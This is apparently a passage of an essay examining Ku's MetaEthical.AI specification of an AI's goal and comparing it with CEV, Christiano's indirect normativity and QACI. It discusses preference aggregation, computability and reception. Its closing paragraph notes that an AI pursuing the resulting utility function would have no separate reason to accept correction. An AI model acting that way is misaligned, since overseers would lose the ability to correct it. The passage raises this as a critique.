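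Ku's account of what the program looks for is closer to Watson's view than to Frankfurt's, although the phrase "higher-order utility function" suggests Frankfurt. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the decision algorithm also reveals which "ethical factors" people are trying to work out when they choose their values. On this reading, the father's standard has authority because he consults it when he asks how to value his daughters. If he then asks whether to trust that standard, he has to consult another, or the same one if it applies to itself. Ku accepts this, and says that we can evaluate a higher-order criterion only by invoking a higher-order criterion.

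That defense works for standards that guide deliberation, but a mere wish about one's desires can have the same form. For example, a young man who grew up in a strict sect may love dancing and be ashamed of loving it. His shame may guide his decisions about what to value just as a considered standard would, and the program would then presumably treat it as one. Agential identity does not help, because the shame is there from the start. Ku compares a rejected criterion to "a prima facie reason that gets overruled", so if the young man also believes that harmless pleasures need no excuse, he may well drop the shame in the continuations where he thinks the matter through. Without that belief, the program may calculate that he would rationally give up his love of dancing.

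Because Ku doubts that any norms bind every agent, Ku could not easily call this result a mistake. The commenter had assumed that such norms exist, and worried that removing people's distortions would make everyone alike. Ku attributes the overlap among human norms to a shared evolutionary history, and expects development and environment to produce subtle differences. A shared norm can also preserve individuality if it takes each person's current state into account. For example, the norm "keep your tastes unless something counts against them" would have different results for a dancer and a sailor.

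### From one person to many

People's idealized values may still differ, so the program has to combine them. It first restates them extensionally, in terms of the things in the world they refer to, which a comment in the code calls "cashing out the meaning of their mental concepts". For example, a father may think of a woman as his child, while a neighbor thinks of her as the woman who repairs bicycles. The program uses the world model to find that both descriptions fit the same woman, and can then compare the father's values about her with the neighbor's.

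Some concepts don't match anything in the world. For example, a man may want above all for his grandfather's spirit to approve of him. If there are no spirits, the program could drop the wish or apply it to the closest match, perhaps what his grandfather would have approved of when he was alive. Either choice affects how much the man's values count, and it isn't obvious which would be faithful to him.

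The program then applies a social welfare function to everyone's restated values. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* suggests thinking of this as "choosing a center of gravity" between them. The utility functions in the 2019 version are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes without recording how much better one is than another. The center of gravity is therefore a compromise ranking that lies close to the individual rankings.

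Orderings are easier to obtain than amounts, and they avoid the question of whether one person's strong preference is stronger than another's. But they leave out information that seems relevant to morality. If six people slightly prefer a later bus and a seventh would lose a job because of it, the seven orderings show only a vote of six to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, combining orderings may be easier to justify for voting than for evaluating welfare. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks alternatives by social welfare may use more information, such as welfare measurements that can be compared between people. Ku's talk of a parliament fits the voting interpretation, but the program's output is the goal of a powerful AI, which is more like the planner's ranking.

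### Gambles and the division of outcomes

A commenter pointed out in 2019 that an ordering of outcomes doesn't determine when an AI should take a risk. Suppose the combined ranking puts outcome A above B and B above C, and the AI can either bring about B for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of A or C. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. The AI should then choose B if B has a utility of 0.7 but gamble if B has a utility of 0.3, even though the ordering is the same in both cases. Nearly every real action has uncertain results, so a goal that only orders outcomes would give an AI very little guidance.

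Ku agreed that the utility functions would probably have to rank lotteries (outcomes with probabilities attached) as well as outcomes, which would supply the missing information. If someone is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7 for that person on the same scale. The gap also affects how Ku idealizes a single person's values, because that step uses a social welfare function to combine the continuations.

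The commenter also noticed that the compromise depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose seven people are choosing what to build on a vacant lot, and an option gets one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it. Ku's function need not count points this way, but the example shows the difficulty. Five people rank a park first, a library second and a parking lot third. The other two rank the library first, the parking lot second and the park third. The park gets 5 × 2 = 10 points and the library gets 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9, so the park wins.

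The parking lot could instead be listed as two options, one with a gray gate and one with a green gate. Nobody cares about the gate's color, so the two would tie in everyone's ranking. The park would then get 5 × 3 = 15 points, but the library would get 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16 and win, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Ku answered that the initial version takes the ontology as given. This explains where the list of outcomes comes from, but not why the choice between a park and a library should depend on it. An oracle could correctly describe the parking lot as one outcome or as two. The program could merge any outcomes that everyone ranks as equal, and the park would win again. But if even one person preferred the gray gate, the program would have to keep the two parking lots separate, and the library would win.

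Other methods of combining people's preferences face this difficulty too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three outcomes, no rule for turning every possible set of individual orderings into a combined ordering can meet all three of these modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it does not make one person a dictator, and it ranks any two outcomes using only how people rank those two. Counting points violates the last condition, which is why the color of a gate can affect what happens to a library.

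Ranking lotteries could help with both problems, because it would let the program add up utilities instead of comparing positions. Dividing the parking lot in two wouldn't change anyone's utilities for the park and the library, so their totals would stay the same. John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 that if each person's ranking of lotteries and the combined ranking all obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the combined ranking ranks two lotteries equally whenever everybody does, then the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones.

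But the rankings do not determine the weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, that person still makes the same choices among lotteries but has ten times the influence on the sum. The program would therefore need a rule for putting different people's utilities on a common scale, which the ordinal version avoided. Ku has not announced a fix for either problem in later posts and comments.

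## Comparison with coherent extrapolated volition, and the reception

Ku's program and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) both give an AI the goal that people would choose on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines people who know more, have thought for longer, have come closer to their own ideals, and have matured together.

The two proposals are based on the values of nearly the same people. CEV includes everyone now alive, and Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Ku's program includes only adults. Animals get no vote in either, though both could protect them. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices we may one day regard with horror, and Ku's program would free the chimpanzees if adults' idealized values favored freeing them strongly enough.

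### What each proposal extrapolates

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B. Ku's program would get this right without idealizing Fred. Fred's utility function ranks having the diamond above not having it, and an AI pursuing that function would open box B.

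In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His brain shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified at his decision if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Ku's program would probably give the same result, because Fred's belief about hatred is a higher-order standard, and the continuations in which he applies it would score well.

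The proposals differ more in how they handle people's influence on one another. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell", so CEV has to model people growing up together. Ku's program idealizes each brain separately and combines the results afterwards. Suppose two sisters disagree about selling the family farm, and each would soften her position after listening to the other. CEV would try to extrapolate that conversation. Ku's program might simulate one sister talking to the other, but only as one continuation among many, and it would not make the simulations of the two sisters match.

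CEV also has a measure called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It resembles Ku's agential identity. Someone who reasoned flawlessly for a thousand years might reach values that their present self could not understand. The distance would be great, but Ku's program would not penalize the result, because the reasoning involved no distortion in Ku's sense. Yudkowsky is more cautious. If our remote future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we could not follow, he thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Ku's specification does not distinguish between promoting and preventing in this way.

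### Disagreement and second thoughts

CEV takes the strength of people's wishes into account. Yudkowsky says that a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one held by 60%. The ordinal rankings in Ku's 2019 version can't record how strong a preference is. CEV would also act only where people's wishes agree, and would need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to rule one out. If the wishes were too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. Ku's social welfare function is supposed to return a ranking however much people disagree.

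Yudkowsky soon had doubts about these rules. In a note he added before finishing the essay, he moved them to a list of features that humanity might choose later, because a system that needed broad agreement for every change could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He wanted CEV to be a starting point whose first task would be to determine what procedure people would want in its place.

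Ku's program returns a utility function and stops. That function might rank shutting down the AI highest if people's idealized values favored that. But if the program had misinterpreted people, the ranking that was supposed to trigger the shutdown would be wrong too. Yudkowsky faces a version of the same problem and accepts that the starting procedure has to work well enough to answer extremely complex questions.

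### What Yudkowsky leaves in words

Yudkowsky openly acknowledges a gap in his proposal, in which the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He warns that calling a process "extrapolation" does not make it extrapolation, since somebody could use the same name for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He expected to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent, and thought that writing an ordinary program for it would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

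Ku wrote such a program, but it could run only on a computer that cannot exist. It represents what Yudkowsky describes as Fred's wants with the utility function of the decision algorithm that best fits Fred's brain. For Yudkowsky's idea of the people we wish we were, Ku uses higher-order utility functions and a rule for weighting continuations. The most obvious omissions are the parts of Yudkowsky's formula about knowing more and growing up together.

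### Christiano's simulated person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, precisely defined a goal for AI seven years before Ku. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom, who uses it for specifying an AI's goal through a procedure that would find it. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, expresses the idea by defining the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano's procedure takes a mathematical model of a person's brain and simulates that person in an environment with enormous amounts of time and computing power. Whatever the simulated person finally concludes defines the AI's goal. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible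 consequences.

In 2021, a commenter on Ku's talk asked how Ku's design compared with Christiano's. The commenter liked Christiano's because it was more agnostic about metaethics, and was not convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. Christiano's simulated person can consider rival theories of what morality is and choose between them, whereas Ku's program has one built in.

Ku replied that simulating a whole person means simulating all of that person's biases. The simulated people might get wiser, but they might also stagnate, go mad in their strange circumstances, or gradually turn into people with different values. Adding mechanisms to prevent this would be like adding epicycles "to correct for garbage input". Ku did not want to trust any human's morality with stakes this high, since even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws. Ku said it would be cleaner to understand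 normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate only that.

This exaggerates the difference between Ku's design and Christiano's. Ku had already given up extracting people's standards directly, so both designs simulate whole people, biases included. But Ku's program scores the simulations and gives the bad ones less weight, while Christiano relies on the simulated person to notice when something has gone wrong. Ku's method is therefore better protected against a person who goes mad without realizing it, but more vulnerable to a mistake in the theory, which a sane simulated person in Christiano's design could reject.

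### Status games

The same commenter doubted that people's "fundamental norms" determine their moral views, which may depend heavily on their surroundings. Status games may be especially important, because people in them adopt moral views partly to look good to their group. Some of these games make people want to lock in their current views and rule out further reflection, and the commenter asked how the program would handle such cases.

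Ku agreed that people's views are often a poor guide to what follows from their norms, but said this was no problem for the theory, because status is one more cause of bias and the program avoids distortions and follows the correct reasoning. This is a good answer for a man who takes up a cause to impress his friends, if his own standards count against choosing causes that way. It does not deal with the case of a woman whose political movement admires constancy, and who has come to think that reconsidering its doctrines would be a betrayal. That belief is now one of her standards for deciding what to value. Refusing to reconsider satisfies the standard, so the refusal is not a distortion, and the program will leave her views unchanged unless her other standards outweigh this one.

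CEV would have trouble with her too, because Yudkowsky wants our wishes extrapolated in the way we want them extrapolated. Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI alignment, thinks the difficulty is general. Dai describes morality as "in large part a status game" and adds that people rarely discuss this because doing so is bad for their status.

### QACI and formal alignment

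Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is a later attempt to define an AI's goal mathematically. A real person receives a question as a piece of data and has a fixed period to write an answer. The goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different, and the definition can chain many such answers into a long deliberation. Like Christiano, Leake leaves the philosophical questions to the people deliberating.

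Leake calls the general approach formal alignment. Its appeal is that we can ask whether maximizing a given formula would have good results, and the answer should not depend, in the limit, on what kind of system does the maximizing. A commenter objected that Ku's scheme does not fit this description because it "actually describes the machinery of the agent". This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the machinery the code describes in detail is that of human brains, and the output is a utility function that any sufficiently capable system could pursue.

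### Could anyone run the code?

A commenter on the launch post expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, and suggested the step described as "map each brain to its rational self's values" as an example. In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku invited readers to name a specific one other than Kolmogorov complexity. The commenter pointed to two lines in the main function and asked whether Ku was assuming whole-brain emulations. Ku said yes, more or less, and explained how the program would use them. Neither of them identified an uncomputable function other than Kolmogorov complexity.

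A finite approximation could in principle replace Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the program could try every description up to a certain length, run each for a limited time, and keep the shortest that works. But with a longer time limit, the program might find a shorter description, which could change which interpretation of a brain ranks best.

Ku describes the running time of the rest as "super-duper exponentially exponential". A small example with invented figures shows why. A brain with two on-off cells has 4 possible states. If the decision algorithm also has 4 states, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map one set to the other, and a program could check them all. A brain with ten such cells has 1,024 states, so the number of mappings to the same algorithm is 4¹⁰²⁴, which has 617 digits. A human brain, with tens of billions of neurons, would have far more.

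This makes the code hard to test. In 2019 about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, and Ku acknowledged that these were generally the easier functions, with simpler test cases. The tests uncovered mostly minor bugs, which Ku thought a sympathetic programmer could have fixed by working out what the code was meant to do. Ku expected many more such bugs in the untested parts.

Ku also reported that during the work the gaps went from philosophical to technical, and then stopped appearing. This was too optimistic, because the problem with gambles came up only in the discussion of the next post, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. An automated test would not have found it, since such a test checks only whether a function does what its author intended, which may itself be wrong.

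### How readers responded

The project has attracted a few serious readers and little wider attention. The launch post's critic called the approach "practically unworkable" but possibly a model of the ideal, and liked its intention and spirit. The commenter who asked about uncomputable functions called it important work and thought that even a schema for friendly AI had great value. Ku welcomed the word "schema", having often thought of the project as a scaffold in which others could replace one philosophical theory with another. Ku hoped the replacements would be more like improving on Newtonian mechanics than like abandoning phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

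The warmest praise came from a commenter who urged people to support the project. Asked why, the commenter called it the most sophisticated sketch of human-friendly AI they had seen and named three milestones in the field: Yudkowsky's CEV in 2004, Christiano's work on alignment through capability amplification in 2016 (a plan for training AI systems, separate from the 2012 definition), and Ku's program in 2019. The commenter thought Ku's schema could conceivably be enough to solve the problem, and was sure that somebody could build a bounded version. The questioner said they would look at the project again and seriously consider donating.

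Ku's 2021 talk drew a modest response on LessWrong, with 21 points and 7 comments in the site's list of posts on metaethics, which runs to January 2026. The seven comments, three of them Ku's own, make up the discussion of Christiano and the thermostat exchange. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, posted less than two months later on a closely related subject, has 128 points and 20 comments. Points reflect an author's following as well as a post's quality, and Ku's material is unusually hard to read. Still, few people have publicly examined the details. General web searches turn up no academic paper that cites the project, although they can miss papers.

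### Should anyone rely on a new metaethical theory?

The lack of scrutiny matters because of an argument in Dai's (2025) *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a post that is not about Ku. As an intern in a software company's cryptography department, Dai had to test a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented, and quickly found a way to break it despite having no experience in the area. Dai argues that cryptographers learn from such episodes not to trust their own inventions. Philosophers rarely learn this, because they can seldom be shown so clearly that an idea is broken, and someone willing to accept strange implications can defend almost anything.

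Dai explains in a footnote that people should go on developing metaethical ideas but should not build highly consequential systems that depend on them. Ku has published an idea and asked for "more eyes on it", so Dai's advice does not count against the project so far, though it would count against building an AI around the specification now.

In the comments, Dai argues that if there are objective moral truths, an AI aligned with human values has the wrong target. Dai also warns that if moral claims cannot be true or false, designers may conclude that people can't be wrong about their values, which would be disastrous if in fact they can. Ku's program could still work despite some mistakes of this sort. If objective moral truths exist and careful reflection leads people to them, the simulated continuations should find them too. Yudkowsky defends CEV in much the same way. But the program would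 miss any moral truths that have no influence on what anyone would conclude.

Dai would prefer designs that turn out acceptably under every plausible metaethical position, or a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical reasoning works) that convinces everyone after extensive review. Ku has a similar ambition and says the theories behind MetaEthical.AI should provide the resources to solve metaphilosophy, with some further work on the details.

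In 2021, Ku had already proposed several safeguards against brittleness. One was to use the theory of meaning to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the metaethical theory in the program, and perhaps to extend the check to cases where we ought to revise the concept. Ideally, the theory would correct itself, so that an adequate starting version eventually became the right one. Ku also suggested making the AI show its work and seeing how well it solves unrelated philosophical problems.

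The check on "ought" is weaker than it sounds because it relies on Ku's metasemantics, so a mistake there could affect both the program and the check. Testing the AI on unrelated problems is a more independent check, at least where people can recognize a good solution. Self-correction depends on starting with an adequate theory, and Ku gives no way to tell when a theory is adequate.

### Getting ethics from a theory of meaning

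Hambly and Yeo, who mention neither Ku nor AI, give three reasons why a theory of meaning cannot justify moral conclusions. Such a theory might say that "right" refers to whatever property plays a certain role in people's moral thinking. If maximizing happiness plays that role, it seems to follow that an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness.

One objection is that the argument skips a check we normally make, for example by considering particular cases, before accepting that a property matters morally. Another is that we usually support a theory of meaning by showing that our moral judgments are true under it, which already assumes that many of them are true. Hambly and Yeo compare this to looking at some striped animals in a zoo and inferring that they are not painted mules. The animals' appearance supports that conclusion only if we already have reason to rule out painted mules.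 The last objection is that the theory of meaning is unnecessary, because the judgments that support it would support the moral conclusion directly.

How much of this applies to Ku depends on which moral thinking the theory uses. Hambly and Yeo consider two versions of a theory by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. If "right" refers to whatever fits people's current moral opinions, all three objections apply. If it refers to whatever would fit their opinions after debate and critical reflection, the argument may escape the first two, because the reflection can include the missing check. Ku's program is closer to the second version, since it simulates people revising their values by their own standards.

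The charge of taking a detour still holds, but Ku needs the theory of meaning for a different purpose, to tell a machine which physical processes count as moral reflection. Whatever justification the results have can then come from that reflection. Hambly and Yeo also discuss an oracle that tells us which theory of meaning is true. They allow that we could then rely on the theory, but only because the oracle, or somebody, must have done the moral checking. Similarly, before people could trust Ku's program, somebody would have to compare its results with careful moral judgment, but nobody can run the program to get those results.

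### Whether to aim for this first

*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a forum post written partly in response to Dai, suggests that people may not need to settle metaethics before building a powerful AI if it reliably does what its user intends. A decent user who tells the AI to "maximize ethical goodness" already means to include considerations they haven't thought of and to exclude favors for their friends. An AI at least as good at philosophy as we are could work out the rest. The post acknowledges that the plan could fail if the user is selfish or shortsighted, or if weaker AI systems have already manipulated people into wanting something absurd, such as a universe full of Coca-Cola.

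This argument challenges the urgency of Ku's project more than its content. An AI that follows intentions has to identify them correctly, which is part of the purpose of Ku's theory of beliefs and desires. But the post suggests that even GPT-4, which newer language models have long since surpassed, understood ordinary intentions quite well without a formal definition. The plan also gives one user's intentions enormous influence, whereas Ku's program includes every adult from the start.

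Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI. In a recent forum discussion, one participant said Yudkowsky had disavowed it almost immediately. Another replied that he had postponed the idea rather than abandoned it, and defended CEV as a picture of what success would look like and a fair basis for sharing the gains from AI. The first participant withdrew the word "disavowed", but still thought that different ways of idealizing people would give different answers, and that it would be safer to begin with an AI that follows instructions or accepts correction. Both points apply to Ku's specification. Its weights for optimality, identity and likelihood are one of many ways to idealize people, and an AI that pursued the resulting utility function would have no separate reason to let anyone correct it.
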